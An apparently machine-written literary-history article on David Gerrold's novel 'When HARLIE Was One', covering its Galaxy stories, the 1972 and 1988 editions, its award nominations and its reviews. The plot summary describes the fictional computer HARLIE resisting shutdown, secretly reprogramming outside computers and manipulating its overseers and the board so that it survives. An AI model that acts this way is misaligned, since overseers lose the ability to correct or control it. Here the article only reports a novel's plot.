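# How David Gerrold's "When HARLIE Was One" Was Written and Published

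## The four HARLIE stories in Galaxy, 1969 to 1972

*When HARLIE Was One* is a 1972 science fiction novel by the American writer David Gerrold. Its title character, HARLIE, is a self-aware computer, and the plot is about whether the company that built it will switch it off. HARLIE first appeared in the science fiction magazine *Galaxy*, which printed four stories about the computer between December 1969 and the summer of 1972: "Oracle for a White Rabbit", "The God Machine", "The Trouble with G.O.D." and "For G.O.D.'s Sake".

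Gerrold was twenty-five when the first HARLIE story came out. He was a television writer known for one script, "The Trouble with Tribbles", a 1967 episode of the original *Star Trek* in which small, purring, fast-breeding animals overrun a space station. His first novel, *The Flying Sorcerers*, which he wrote with Larry Niven, did not come out as a book until 1971, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Gerrold, David*.

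The name HARLIE originally stood for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents. Despite the word "Robot", HARLIE does not walk around. People talk with it by typing, and it types back. In *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, a reference article on the novel, Novotny (2019) describes the machine as the first self-aware, self-programming computer, made by a firm named Human Analogue Computers in the late twentieth century. "Self-programming" means that HARLIE can rewrite its own instructions, so the people in charge of it have to ask it what it is doing.

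Dr. David Auberson, a research psychologist, runs the project, asks most of the questions and acts as HARLIE's mentor. Don Handley, the engineer who designed the machine, assists him. Their superiors are Dorne, the chairman of the board, and Carl Elzer, a new director who has noticed how much money HARLIE costs and wants to shut it down and sell the parts. Auberson has to show that HARLIE can earn enough to justify its cost. HARLIE responds by designing a far larger computer, the G.O.D. machine (Graphic Omniscient Device), which would have access to all knowledge. The specifications run to 180,000 feet of printout, or about 34 miles. The other two main characters Novotny lists are Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary, and Dr. Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE possible. HARLIE plays matchmaker between Stimson and Auberson, and writes to Kroft in secret.

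That is the cast of the finished book. The first story needs only HARLIE and Auberson.

### Galaxy under a new owner

Galaxy had just changed hands when it bought the stories. Its March 1969 issue names Galaxy Publishing Corporation as the publisher and Robert M. Guinn as the company's president. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl was the editor, and he was still the editor in May, according to *Galaxy Magazine, May 1969* on the bibliographic website Author Wars. There was no June issue. The July issue had a new publisher, Universal Publishing and Distributing Corporation, and a new editor, Ejler Jakobsson, according to Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, July 1969*. It had 164 pages, down from 196 in May, at the same price of 60 cents.

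The new owners had bought a magazine in decline. The record for the January 1969 issue gives an average circulation of 75,300. Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, December 1969* gives 51,479, from the statement of ownership in the issue that carried the first HARLIE story. So *Galaxy* had lost nearly a third of its circulation in about a year. Jakobsson deserves little of the blame, because such statements average the preceding twelve months, and Pohl and Guinn were still in charge for most of that time.

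Jakobsson nevertheless has a poor reputation. Rich Horton, who reviews old magazines for the website Black Gate, covers his career in *Galaxy, September 1972* (2014). Jakobsson was a Finn who came to the United States in 1926, aged fifteen. He worked on *Astonishing Stories* and *Super Science Stories* in the 1940s, edited the second for a couple of years from 1949, and then left the field until *Galaxy*. Horton thinks he knew little about the science fiction of his own day, but rejects the common charge that he knew nothing about the genre. Jakobsson had help with newer science fiction from two assistants, the managing editor Judy-Lynn Benjamin and the features editor Lester del Rey, who later married and co-founded the Del Rey imprint. The contents and staff lists in Larque Press' *Ejler Jakobsson* also show Pohl as "editor emeritus" until June 1970, and the issue with the second HARLIE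 story has an editorial by him.

The change of editors may have been good luck for a beginner. Horton retells Joe Haldeman's account of selling his first story, "Out of Phase". Pohl had rejected it but offered to look again if Haldeman cut the first four pages to one. Haldeman cut them to a single word and resubmitted the story. Jakobsson had taken over by then, and he accepted it, Haldeman guesses, because he thought Pohl already had. Gerrold's first HARLIE story appeared five months after Jakobsson's first issue, and it is unclear which editor saw it first.

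### "Oracle for a White Rabbit", December 1969

Only the first story has a usable account of its contents, in the blog review *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019). The story opens partway through a problem described only as "same thing but worse". Auberson sits down at the keyboard and asks HARLIE what the matter is. HARLIE types back four lines of verse, all in capitals, about circles that never end, a dark that turned into light, and rays of life that "TURNED CORNERS WITHOUT BENDING".

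The reviewer calls this "not great poetry, but intriguing", which seems about right. The lines make little sense, but they rhyme ("ending" with "bending"), which is a small clue that the machine has not simply broken down.

HARLIE turns out to be distorting its own senses on purpose, much as a person might with a drug, and trying to make art out of the result. It wants to understand human beings, who are not rational. Novotny, retelling the episode as it appears in the novel, uses the slang of the period and says that HARLIE "trips out". The review takes the story's title as a nod to Lewis Carroll's *Alice in Wonderland*, and by 1969 the rock band Jefferson Airplane had already turned Carroll's rabbit into a drug reference with the song "White Rabbit". An oracle is a source of wisdom that answers plain questions in riddles. If HARLIE is the oracle, the rabbit is presumably Auberson.

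All this exasperates Auberson, because he and his colleagues designed HARLIE to be rational. He assumes that a made thing has the purpose its maker gave it, so HARLIE is malfunctioning whenever it stops being rational. HARLIE does not dispute this assumption but applies it to Auberson, and the story ends with the question of what the programmer exists for if the programmed machine exists to be rational.

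It is a better move than it first appears. If Auberson names a purpose of his own, HARLIE can measure his conduct against it, just as he has been measuring HARLIE's. If he admits that he has none, or doesn't know of one, he has to explain why a lack of purpose is acceptable in a psychologist and a fault in a computer. Auberson could also have answered that HARLIE's behaviour was rational all along, because HARLIE wanted to learn about irrational creatures and picked a method suited to the subject, though neither account reports that he did. On that view, the machine had not malfunctioned, and the poetry was part of its research.

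The two accounts word the final question differently. In the review, it is about the programmer's purpose, which could mean one man and his job. In Novotny's summary of the novel, HARLIE asks about the purpose of human existence, and Auberson is stunned and has no answer. The difference may only be paraphrase, or Gerrold may have widened the question when he wrote the book.

The reviewer says this does not work as a complete story, and that the *Galaxy* pieces as a whole "never felt like stories" and read more like fragments of a novel. The reviewer likes the closing question but says it does not settle the argument about art and reason that the story began. This criticism has some merit, since "Same thing but worse" refers to earlier trouble that the reader has not seen, and nobody answers HARLIE at the end.

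But the story does end on a reversal, as plenty of magazine stories have. Auberson starts out asking the questions and ends up unable to answer. Gerrold apparently thought the story could stand alone. Author Wars' *Oracle for a White Rabbit* lists it in his Ballantine paperback collection *With a Finger in My I* and again in a 2018 electronic collection, *In the Deadlands*. If he had considered it a loose chapter, he would have had little reason to reprint it by itself once the whole novel was on sale. It seems fairest to call the story a complete anecdote with an unfinished argument.

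*Galaxy* published "Oracle for a White Rabbit" in its December 1969 issue but gave the cover to another story, "Half Past Human", which also became part of a novel, *Half Past Human*. The British edition, priced at five shillings, carried "Oracle for a White Rabbit" a month later, in January 1970.

### "The God Machine", May 1970

The second story, "The God Machine", appeared five months after the first. Telltale Books' *The God Machine* classes it and the other three HARLIE stories as novelettes, which the Nebula Awards rules define as stories of 7,500 to 17,500 words. Larque Press' contents list places it between a James Blish story and a short piece by Arthur C. Clarke. The issue also held the second part of Robert Silverberg's serial *The Tower of Glass*, and Silverberg had both the cover and the author profile. The British edition printed "The God Machine" in June, according to Author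 Wars' *The God Machine*, which lists no later collection for it. Gerrold reprinted the first story on its own but seems not to have done so with the second.

Its plot is much harder to establish. Telltale Books leaves the synopsis blank in its entries for all four stories, and Novotny summarizes the novel without noting which episodes had already appeared in which issue. Any account of what happens in the second, third and fourth stories is therefore an inference from their titles and the novel.

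The outline of "The God Machine" can be inferred fairly safely from the novel. Gerrold had put the words "God" and "machine" together by May 1970, and in the novel the G.O.D. machine is HARLIE's great project. The story would then be about a computer whose maker can't tell it what anything is for, so it sets out to build something that can. That would follow from the end of "Oracle for a White Rabbit". But the acronym may not have existed yet. Larque Press and Telltale Books both print the 1970 title with an ordinary "God", while the two titles from 1972 have the full stops of an abbreviation. Novotny prints "GOD" in capitals, so the spelling may reflect only the habits of cataloguers. If the plain spelling is Gerrold's, the god machine of 1970 could be HARLIE itself.

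It is equally uncertain whether the story reaches its own ending. If it introduces the G.O.D. project, it is very unlikely to conclude it, because two more stories with G.O.D. in their titles followed.

### Two years without HARLIE

The series then stopped for two years. *Galaxy* printed no HARLIE story in 1971 and published half of the series in 1972, so some accounts of the novel are wrong to date the magazine stories "1969 to 1971".

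| Story | Issue of *Galaxy* | Months since the previous story |
|---|---|---|
| "Oracle for a White Rabbit" | December 1969 | – |
| "The God Machine" | May 1970 | 5 |
| "The Trouble with G.O.D." | May-June 1972 | 24 |
| "For G.O.D.'s Sake" | July-August 1972 | 2 |

The last two stories came out in 1972, the same year as the novel. The mistake is easy to make if one assumes that all the stories appeared in earlier years than the book.

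Gerrold also published other fiction between the HARLIE stories. According to SF Encyclopedia, *The Flying Sorcerers* began as a serial, "The Misspelled Magician", in the magazine *If*. The first part appeared in the May-June 1970 issue, so Gerrold had work in two science fiction magazines that May. The expanded book followed in 1971, and his first solo novel, *Space Skimmer*, in 1972.

By the autumn of 1970 *Galaxy* had also gone from 160 pages to 192, from 60 cents to 75, and from monthly to bimonthly. The new schedule explains the double dates on the later stories, and it meant that "The Trouble with G.O.D." and "For G.O.D.'s Sake" ran in consecutive issues. Someone who picked up the magazine in the spring of 1972 might well have come to these two long instalments without having heard of HARLIE.

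The first two stories appeared five months apart, which suggests that Gerrold was returning to a character he liked. The last two ran back to back after a long gap, in the same year as the novel. They look more like parts of a manuscript that was already finished or close to it, though the dates alone can't prove that.

### "The Trouble with G.O.D." and "For G.O.D.'s Sake", 1972

Sources differ on the title of the third story. Novotny has "The Trouble with G.O.D.", while Telltale Books has *Trouble with G.O.D*, without the article. With the article, the title clearly echoes "The Trouble with Tribbles", the script that had made Gerrold's name, and he very likely intended the joke.

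In the novel, the G.O.D. machine causes trouble because HARLIE has taken Auberson's request for a profitable idea completely seriously. The miles of specifications throw the company and its branches into an uproar, and it is unclear whether HARLIE is infallible or has overlooked the chaos its proposal creates. Meanwhile, Auberson learns that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. This puts him in an awkward position, because HARLIE has to make money to survive, but the abilities that might let it do so frighten its owners. The blog review *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* gives this situation as an example of the book's intrigues and calls it "stunningly convoluted in a beautiful manner". Some of this material probably made up the third story, but how much is a guess.

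"For G.O.D.'s Sake" came last, and Telltale Books' *For G.O.D.’s Sake* gives its date as July-August 1972. The title is a pun on an exasperated exclamation and the question of whether all this is being done for the company, humanity or the machine. The novel ends on that question, with a confrontation before the board of directors, so the last story may well cover the same material. If so, it is the most likely of the four to have a real ending, though a reader who had missed the earlier stories would have had a lot to catch up on.

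The magazine versions may also differ from what Gerrold submitted. Writers complained that Jakobsson meddled with their copy, and Black Gate describes the text of Silverberg's *Dying Inside* that *Galaxy* serialised in 1972 as bowdlerized. That serial concluded in the September issue, directly after "For G.O.D.'s Sake". There is no evidence that Jakobsson did the same to Gerrold, but where a HARLIE story and the novel differ in wording, Gerrold may have been restoring his original text rather than revising it.

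### Readers' letters

Galaxy gave its readers little chance to respond to the first two stories. Larque Press's contents lists for 1970 show no letters column from February until the October-November issue, five months after "The God Machine". That column printed letters with Jakobsson's replies. In one letter, Steve Larue of Denver praised the book reviewer Algis Budrys and told the magazine not to "forsake the Story for the Message", because entertainment still came first. He was not writing about HARLIE, but a reader with his views might have objected to a series made up largely of conversations between a psychologist and a computer.

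The same quarrel continued in 1972. The September issue was the first that could have carried reactions to "For G.O.D.'s Sake", but its letters from Judith Hochberg and Charles Gifford, Jr. did not respond to HARLIE. Both disagreed with Cy Chauvin, an earlier correspondent who had apparently insisted that science fiction should have a purpose.

The 2019 blog review mentions one hostile reader, who complained that HARLIE was just "redigested HAL 9000", after the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reviewer does not say who this reader was, or where or when they made the remark, so it could come from any time in the fifty years after the first story appeared.

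## From magazine stories to novel, and the 1988 revision

*Galaxy* published HARLIE in four instalments over two and a half years. The novel joins them into one plot about a company that must decide whether to keep funding a machine it does not understand.

### The plot to its end

The episode from "Oracle for a White Rabbit" comes early in the book. Auberson has to prove that HARLIE can turn a profit, but according to Novotny's *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, Dorne and Elzer have already decided to "pull HARLIE's plug".

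HARLIE does not hide its reprogramming of outside computers very well. It matches Auberson with Annie Stimson so obviously that it seems to want him to notice, and Novotny puts "discovers" in quotation marks when describing how Auberson finds the secret letters to Dr. Kroft. Auberson and Handley start to worry that the machine really is out of control.

The 180,000 feet of specifications for the G.O.D. machine come next, with detailed instructions for carrying out the project. With all that knowledge, HARLIE could solve every problem and become a sort of god to humanity. Auberson, who had asked for a way to make money, has to defend the project before the board.

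Auberson goes into the meeting sure that HARLIE is doomed. Kroft, who turns out to be a major shareholder, saves it by bullying the directors into accepting the proposal. Auberson and his colleagues learn only afterward that the G.O.D. machine will not be the salvation he had imagined. It will be useful mainly to HARLIE, which has been manipulating events all along. Auberson is left thinking that humanity may have to find a "new game" to play.

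The ending changes how the earlier episodes read. Kroft owns a large block of shares, and Stimson works for the chairman who wants HARLIE gone, so both would be very useful to a computer planning to survive a board vote. Novotny does not make the connection with Stimson, and the matchmaking may be simple kindness, but it is hard to see as innocent on a second reading.

Elzer is greedy and wants to scrap HARLIE because it costs too much. A much better argument for switching it off is that it has been reprogramming other people's computers and steering the people in charge of it. Auberson and Handley know enough to make that argument, but Auberson is busy defending the machine. In the first story he assumed that a made thing has the purpose its maker gave it, but by the last chapter he has helped HARLIE carry out a purpose of its own.

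### Is the book a fix-up?

SF Encyclopedia calls the novel a "fixup", meaning a novel assembled from previously published stories, usually with some rewriting and new linking material. The label fits the first two stories well enough, since they came out in December 1969 and May 1970 and Gerrold had two years to work them into something longer.

It fits the last two stories poorly. Ballantine's printing history, which Author Wars copies from a 1975 paperback, lists a book club edition first, in July 1972. The last story, "For G.O.D.'s Sake", appeared in the July-August issue of *Galaxy*. A publisher needs the text months before a book goes on sale, so Gerrold must have delivered the novel's ending well before the magazine published that story.

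"The Trouble with G.O.D.", which appeared in the May-June issue, was almost certainly too late as well. Author Wars' entry for the hardcover, *When Harlie Was One*, records the code C22 on page 246. Collectors usually read the letter in these Doubleday codes as the year and the number as the week, which would put the printing around the end of May 1972.

So either Gerrold took the two 1972 stories out of a manuscript he had already finished, or he prepared the magazine and book versions side by side. He had done something similar two years before, when *If* serialised *The Flying Sorcerers* ahead of the book. Half of this novel was probably written before the stories, the reverse of the order that "fix-up" implies.

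The copyright notices don't show whether Gerrold reused text from the stories in the novel. Author Wars has a note that "Harlie also appeared in" the four stories, with a copyright date for each. If that is the book's own wording, it is oddly weak, since it would be true even if Gerrold had not reused a single paragraph. The computer security researcher Steve Bellovin made a stronger claim in a 1992 newsgroup post about the novel. He wrote that portions of the book had appeared earlier, but he did not know which ones.

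The 1972 novel may have begun as a longer manuscript. In *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"* (1994), Tim May, a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy, quoted Bellovin's post and recalled reading interviews in which Gerrold said that he and his publisher had cut the original manuscript for publication in 1972. If that is right, a complete novel existed before the book club edition, and *Galaxy* could have taken its extracts from it.

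But May was writing from memory, with his copy packed away, and warned twice that he might be wrong. He thought the cuts had removed a section about a computer virus, and that the publisher restored some of it in later printings, after John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* had made such programs interesting. This detail looks doubtful, because Ballantine's second printing dates from March 1975, which is very early for a response to Brunner, and has exactly as many pages as the first. A later printing could still fit his account. Bellovin quoted a passage about the virus from what he called the original version, but did not say which printing he had.

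Judging by length, the magazine had already printed roughly a third to five-sixths of the novel before it came out in 1972. Four novelettes at 7,500 to 17,500 words each come to between 30,000 and 70,000 words, and the 279-page Ballantine paperback has about 84,000 words at 300 words a page. Pages of dialogue hold fewer words, so the book's true word count may be lower and the magazine's share higher.

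The romance is the most likely addition to the novel. "Oracle for a White Rabbit" has no part for Annie Stimson, and a magazine series about a talking computer could work without her. This is a guess. Only comparing the four issues with the book would show which chapters Gerrold wrote for the novel, and even that would not show whether he already had a novel in mind in 1969.

### Gerrold's own account

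About forty years later, Gerrold described what he had been trying to do. In *David Gerrold*, an interview the horror writer JG Faherty did for the Horror Writers Association when Gerrold joined, he said that as a boy he had collected complete sets of several science fiction magazines, including *Galaxy*, and had also read many mainstream best-sellers. He noticed that science fiction novels did not do certain things, and these limits seemed to him self-imposed.

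He therefore tried to write *When HARLIE Was One* "with a mainstream sensibility", which to him meant grown-up relationships and conversation, a fully developed love story, and "some of the first real sex scenes in science fiction". He called the plan "pretty ambitious" and added that he could have failed badly.

The claim about the sex scenes is too generous. Gerrold was early, especially for a book that a mail-order club sent to its members, but he was not the first. Philip José Farmer's "The Lovers", about a man's affair with an alien who looks like a woman, came out in a science fiction magazine in 1952. Farmer was not very explicit, and Gerrold may have written "real" to exclude stories of that kind. But Norman Spinrad's *Bug Jack Barron* would still count. It had enough sex in it that the British chain W. H. Smith refused to stock the magazine serialising it in 1968, and it came out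 as a book the next year.

His publisher did not emphasize the romance either. In September 1972, *Son of the WSFA Journal*, a fanzine of the Washington Science Fiction Association, printed a blurb for the book (WSFA, 1972). It describes a computer "who thinks he is human...only more so", who has his own psychologist and spends his days "chortling in his circuits and writing kooky verse" until the directors threaten to pull his plug. The blurb does not mention Auberson's love life. Readers who bought the paperback because of this description would have expected a comedy.

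Gerrold dedicated the book to Steven Earl Parent, calling him an "old friend". Members of the Manson family murdered Parent in Los Angeles in August 1969, four months before the first HARLIE story came out. In the interview, Gerrold mentions in passing that the late sixties were "personally harrowing", but he doesn't give the reason.

Gerrold also told Faherty that this was his first novel. SF Encyclopedia lists *The Flying Sorcerers* (1971) as his first, and *Space Skimmer* (1972) as the first he wrote alone. Gerrold may not count *The Flying Sorcerers* because he wrote it with Larry Niven. *Space Skimmer* is harder to explain, since it came out in the same year as *When HARLIE Was One* and the encyclopedia does not give the months.

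He may have been thinking of the order in which he wrote them. HARLIE was in print by the end of 1969, before any of his other novels had appeared in any form. He also published a third solo novel in 1972, *Yesterday's Children*, which he based on an outline that *Star Trek* had turned down. Hardly anyone writes three novels from scratch and publishes them all in the same year, so he must have written some of this work earlier. The publication dates are therefore weak evidence of which one he finished first.

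### The editions of 1972 and 1975

Nelson Doubleday published the novel first, as a hardcover for members of the Science Fiction Book Club. Ballantine then published a paperback for sale in shops.

| Edition | Date | Pages | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Doubleday, book club hardcover | July or August 1972 | 247 | $1.49 |
| Ballantine paperback, first printing | October 1972 | 279 | $1.25 |
| Ballantine paperback, second printing | March 1975 | 279 | $1.50 |
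| Bantam Spectra paperback, Release 2.0 | July 1988 | 287, plus 13 preliminary pages | $3.95 |

Ballantine's printing history dates the hardcover to July, while WSFA lists it as the book club's August selection. The dates could both be right if the club mailed its August books in late July.

No hardcover preceded the book club edition of *When HARLIE Was One*. Most book club editions are cheap reprints of an earlier hardcover, so collectors don't normally care for them. This one is not marked as a first edition, but Author Wars explains that the Nelson Doubleday imprint indicated original publication for the Doubleday clubs, and cites the bibliographer L. W. Currey in support. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *David Gerrold* also cites the book club edition. Ballantine still sold its paperback as an "original", which was true only in that no other paperback or bookshop edition had come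 before it.

The Nelson Doubleday hardcover and the Ballantine paperback, both from 1972, were American editions, although some reference pages describe the hardcover as British. SF Encyclopedia places Nelson Doubleday in Garden City, New York, the price was in dollars, and a fan club near Washington told its members about the book as a club selection. Ballantine did have some copies of the paperback made in Canada. Author Wars records a printing there with a cover from the United States, a price of 1.25 Canadian dollars, and a cover art credit to Jacques Wyr.

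The paperback was one of five books that Gerrold published with Ballantine in two years. *The Flying Sorcerers*, about an explorer stranded on a primitive planet where the locals take his technology for magic, came out in 1971. So did *Protostars*, an anthology of sixteen stories that he edited with Stephen Goldin, whose name Ballantine left off. It included stories by James Tiptree Jr. and Pamela Sargent, and Gerrold's own "Afternoon With a Dead Bus".

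In 1972 Ballantine also published *Space Skimmer*, about a man searching for a vanished galactic empire and its spaceships, and *With a Finger in My I*, the collection that reprinted "Oracle for a White Rabbit". SF Encyclopedia calls some of the collection's stories "occasionally precious" and describes the title story as a fantasy about solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists. When Faherty asked who had helped him at the start of his career, Gerrold named writers such as Harlan Ellison and Anne McCaffrey, as well as Betty Ballantine, who had founded the company with her husband Ian.

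### Release 2.0

By the late 1980s the computers in the novel looked dated. Gerrold revised the book, and Bantam published the new version in July 1988 as *When HARLIE Was One (Release 2.0)*, numbered like a software release. He seems to have finished the revision in 1987, because the bibliography in Author Wars' *David Gerrold* lists a piece in the volume called "Author's Notes on the 1987 Edition".

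Gerrold apparently insisted to readers of Release 2.0 that the first version was flawed and out of date. Derek, a contributor to a mailing list for collectors of old computers, recalled this when he asked how the two versions differed, and he found the resemblance to the software industry "frightening".

Release 2.0 changes what HARLIE stands for. According to FictionDB's *When Harlie Was One*, the name is now short for Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine. The new version drops "Robot", which didn't suit a machine without a body, and "Life Input Equivalents", which meant little. "Engine" was up to date, since programmers in the 1980s called the reasoning part of an expert system its "inference engine". Gerrold had to keep the same initials, which limited his choice of words. He seems to have made up "Lethetic", which is not an ordinary English word.

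SF Encyclopedia finds that the 1988 revision improves the telling and updates the technology, but "does not significantly sophisticate Gerrold's rendering ...". It also criticizes the novel in general, saying that Gerrold writes about life's problems with an "air of profundity" that the content does not entirely earn.

The criticism of the AI is probably fair, but Gerrold probably could not have addressed it without writing a different book. HARLIE sulks, flirts by proxy, writes verse and outwits a board of directors, as a clever and rather manipulative person might, and the plot needs all of this except possibly the verse. Gerrold could update the hardware without changing the character much, but a machine that thought in a less human way would not have cared who Auberson loved.

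BenBella Books, which published the January 2014 edition, calls the 1988 text "expanded". Bantam's main text is eight pages longer than Ballantine's, but this is only weak evidence of expansion because a change of typeface could account for the difference. Gerrold may have cut material as well as added it. His revision also affects the history of the word "virus", and Bellovin specified that he was quoting the original, not Release 2.0.

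BenBella's edition uses the revised text, Release 2.0, as do the electronic and audio versions that FictionDB lists. Anyone who wants the original text, which the 1973 award voters read, will need a second-hand copy from the 1970s.

Readers can easily miss the revision because the publisher's description gives the date 1972 before mentioning it. The blogger Terence Eden read the novel in June 2022, just after the news that someone at Google had come to believe its AI was sentient. In *Book Review* (2022), he enjoyed seeing "how the state-of-the-art was perceived in 1972", but added a major caveat because he had read the revised version. Eden also credited the novel with influencing Douglas Adams's comedy *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and even the idea of computer viruses and hacking. However, some of the computing in the revised text that seems far-sighted for 1972 to a modern reader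 may date from the late 1980s, when Gerrold had seen how computing was developing.

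## Award nominations and reviews

*When HARLIE Was One* was a finalist for the Nebula and the Hugo, the two main American science fiction awards, but lost both to Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*. The voters read the original text, while some of the novel's later critics read only Release 2.0.

### How the awards worked

"When HARLIE Was One" was nominated for the Nebula and Hugo awards for books of 1972. Bibliographies date the Nebula nomination to 1972 and the Hugo nomination to 1973 because the Science Fiction Writers of America dates a Nebula by the year the books came out, while the World Science Fiction Convention dates a Hugo by the year of the ceremony. Both ceremonies took place in 1973, the Nebulas in the spring and the Hugos on 2 September at Torcon 2, that year's convention, in Toronto.

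Members of the professional writers' association nominated and voted for the Nebula, while anyone who had paid to join the convention could take part in choosing the Hugo. Donald Franson, a fan who spent years tracking down old ballots, describes the Hugo rules in *The Hugo Nominations* (1977). Members of the current and previous year's conventions could nominate, which in 1973 meant Torcon 2 and the 1972 convention in Los Angeles. Only Torcon 2 members could vote on the final ballot, which they had to return before the convention opened.

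Voters ranked the finalists in order of preference. The organisers first counted only the first choices, then dropped the book with the fewest and passed each of its ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeated this until one book had more than half the votes. Franson thought a disadvantage of this system was that a popular second choice could win. That can happen, but only if the book has enough first choices to survive the early rounds.

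*Galaxy* had already printed two of the HARLIE stories in 1969 and 1970, but the Nebula rules allow novels expanded from earlier stories. The Hugo voters evidently treated this one as a new book too.

### The finalists and the results

The Hugo ballot had six novels and the Nebula ballot seven. Hugo rules had limited each category to five finalists since 1971, but Franson writes that conventions sometimes exceeded the limit. Four novels appeared on both ballots: Asimov's, Gerrold's and two by Robert Silverberg (Super Doomed Planet, *The Venn Diagram of Science Fiction and Fantasy Awards*, 2021). The table combines the two ballots with the rankings from the readers' poll run by the fan newspaper *Locus*.

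| Novel | Author | Hugo, 1973 | Nebula, 1972 | *Locus* poll, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Gods Themselves* | Isaac Asimov | Winner | Winner | 1st |
| *When HARLIE Was One* | David Gerrold | 2nd | Finalist | 4th |
| *There Will Be Time* | Poul Anderson | 3rd | – | 7th |
| *The Book of Skulls* | Robert Silverberg | Finalist | Finalist | 2nd |
| *Dying Inside* | Robert Silverberg | Finalist | Finalist | 3rd |
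| *A Choice of Gods* | Clifford D. Simak | Finalist | – | 5th |
| *The Sheep Look Up* | John Brunner | – | Finalist | 6th |
| *The Iron Dream* | Norman Spinrad | – | Finalist | 10th |
| *What Entropy Means to Me* | George Alec Effinger | – | Finalist | 12th |

Fancyclopedia's *1973 Best Novel Hugo* reports that HARLIE placed second in the Hugos and explains that Torcon published the order of only the first three books. Most accounts of the novel don't mention this placing, which is a better result than "finalist" suggests.

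HARLIE was the only finalist on either ballot with a computer as its central character. *The Gods Themselves* is about scientists who ignore warnings of a catastrophe, and about aliens in a parallel universe. *Dying Inside* follows a telepath who is losing his gift, and *The Book of Skulls* concerns a secret cult that offers immortality. Simak's novel takes place on an Earth from which most people have vanished, while Anderson's is an old-fashioned adventure about a man who can travel through time. The novels nominated only for the Nebula were harsher or odder. Brunner's is about environmental collapse, and Spinrad's is presented as a fantasy novel by Adolf Hitler.

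Few people took part in the Hugo vote. George Flynn's *Hugo Voting* (1995) gives 350 nominating ballots and 708 final ballots for 1973, when about 2,200 people had joined Torcon in advance. Asimov therefore needed at most 355 votes for a majority. Conventions did not routinely release full counts until the late 1970s, so how close Gerrold came is unknown. The number of nominations he received is also unknown. Between 1978 and 1996, excluding two overseas conventions with very low turnouts, the novel that reached the ballot with the fewest nominations had between 25 and 96, so a few dozen people may have been enough to make HARLIE a finalist.

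*Locus* set up its poll to give Hugo voters recommendations, according to LibraryThing's *Locus Award 1973*. Dreaming About Other Worlds' *1973 Locus Award Nominees* (2008) lists all 21 novels that *Locus* readers ranked, including two by Gerrold, HARLIE and, in nineteenth place, *Yesterday's Children*. The readers ranked both of Silverberg's novels above HARLIE, while the Hugo voters ranked them below it.

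Vote-splitting is an unlikely explanation, because under the Hugo system a ballot for one Silverberg novel could pass to the other. Price may have mattered more. Gerrold's book was a $1.25 paperback, and The Hugo Awards' *1973 Hugo Awards* lists the paperback house Signet as the publisher of Anderson's, which came third. Scribner's published both of Silverberg's novels as hardcovers. One weakness of this explanation is that anyone who bought *Galaxy* could have read a toned-down version of *Dying Inside* there for much less.

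Fiction from *Galaxy* did well in the 1973 Hugos. The May-June 1972 issue contained both an instalment of *The Gods Themselves* and "The Trouble with G.O.D.", parts of the eventual winner and the runner-up. The next issue had "For G.O.D.'s Sake" and the first part of *Dying Inside*. Jakobsson got little credit for this. Torcon was the first convention to give a Hugo for best professional editor instead of best magazine, and he was not among the five finalists. *Locus* readers ranked *Galaxy* fourth among the magazines.

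HARLIE finished second to Asimov's novel for the Hugo. Super Doomed Planet calls 1972 "a bland year for novels" and attributes Asimov's win to a feeling that it was "great this old guy was still writing". Asimov was 53, but he had published little science fiction for years, and his return probably did win him votes. If so, losing to him was no disgrace. But the year was less bland than the Hugo ballot. Voters could have nominated *The Sheep Look Up* or Gene Wolfe's *The Fifth Head of Cerberus*, both of which have lasted better than most of the books they did nominate. HARLIE's nomination shows that it was popular, but is weaker evidence that it was one of the best novels of 1972.

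Gerrold was a finalist for the Hugo and the Nebula again the next year, with his time-travel novel *The Man Who Folded Himself*, and lost both to Arthur C. Clarke. He eventually won both awards for "The Martian Child", a 1994 story about a writer who adopts a disturbed boy.

### The magazine stories and "In the Deadlands"

None of the four HARLIE stories seems to have received a nomination of its own. The last two came out in 1972, and neither is among that year's Hugo finalists for short fiction. The first two, "Oracle for a White Rabbit" and "The God Machine", would have had to compete with short stories because the Hugos had no novelette category in 1970 or 1971. The members restored the category at the Los Angeles convention in 1972, in time for the last two.

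The novelette Gerrold had on the Nebula ballot that year was a different story, "In the Deadlands". Author Wars' *In the Deadlands* records the nomination of this story, which first appeared in *With a Finger in My I* and later gave its title to an electronic collection. His fellow writers therefore nominated him for both a novel and a novelette published in 1972. "In the Deadlands" lost to Poul Anderson's "Goat Song", a retelling of the Orpheus myth in which a giant computer named SUM takes the part of the god of the dead.

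### Theodore Sturgeon in Galaxy

The best-documented review from the time is by Theodore Sturgeon, which Author Wars lists in the January-February 1973 issue of *Galaxy*. Sturgeon was a well-known science fiction writer who, like Gerrold, had written for the original *Star Trek*. He wrote that the novel "carries a good freight of social and psychological insight".

*Galaxy* had published the HARLIE stories, so a good review of the book reflected well on the magazine's own taste. That is a reason for some caution, but Sturgeon had his own reputation to protect, and *Galaxy* did not publish the book. The review's date may have mattered more, because the issue came out at about the time Hugo members were choosing their nominees.

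Sturgeon praised the book's observations about people. The praise suits a novel in which a psychologist does most of the talking to the machine and a company's directors decide the machine's future. Later critics have questioned this aspect of the book most.

### Is the book as deep as it sounds?

SF Encyclopedia criticizes the novel's "air of profundity", which is most noticeable in the ending. Auberson's remark about a "new game" sounds like an answer to HARLIE's question about the purpose of human beings, but the book does not explain what the game would be or why anyone should play it.

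A defender could reply that a novel may raise a question without answering it. The blogger G. M. Gauthier, whose *Book Review: When Harlie Was One* is by far the longest critique of the novel's ideas, accepts this when he compares the book's conversations about love to Plato's dialogues, which often end without an answer. He objects that HARLIE talks with such assurance that a careless reader will think the questions have been resolved. That objection is probably the best explanation of what the encyclopedia's phrase means in practice.

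Gauthier read Release 2.0 in the 2014 edition. In the preface, Gerrold admits that he rewrote much of the dialogue and advises readers to avoid the original. Gauthier's criticism of particular conversations may therefore concern lines that voters in 1973 never saw.

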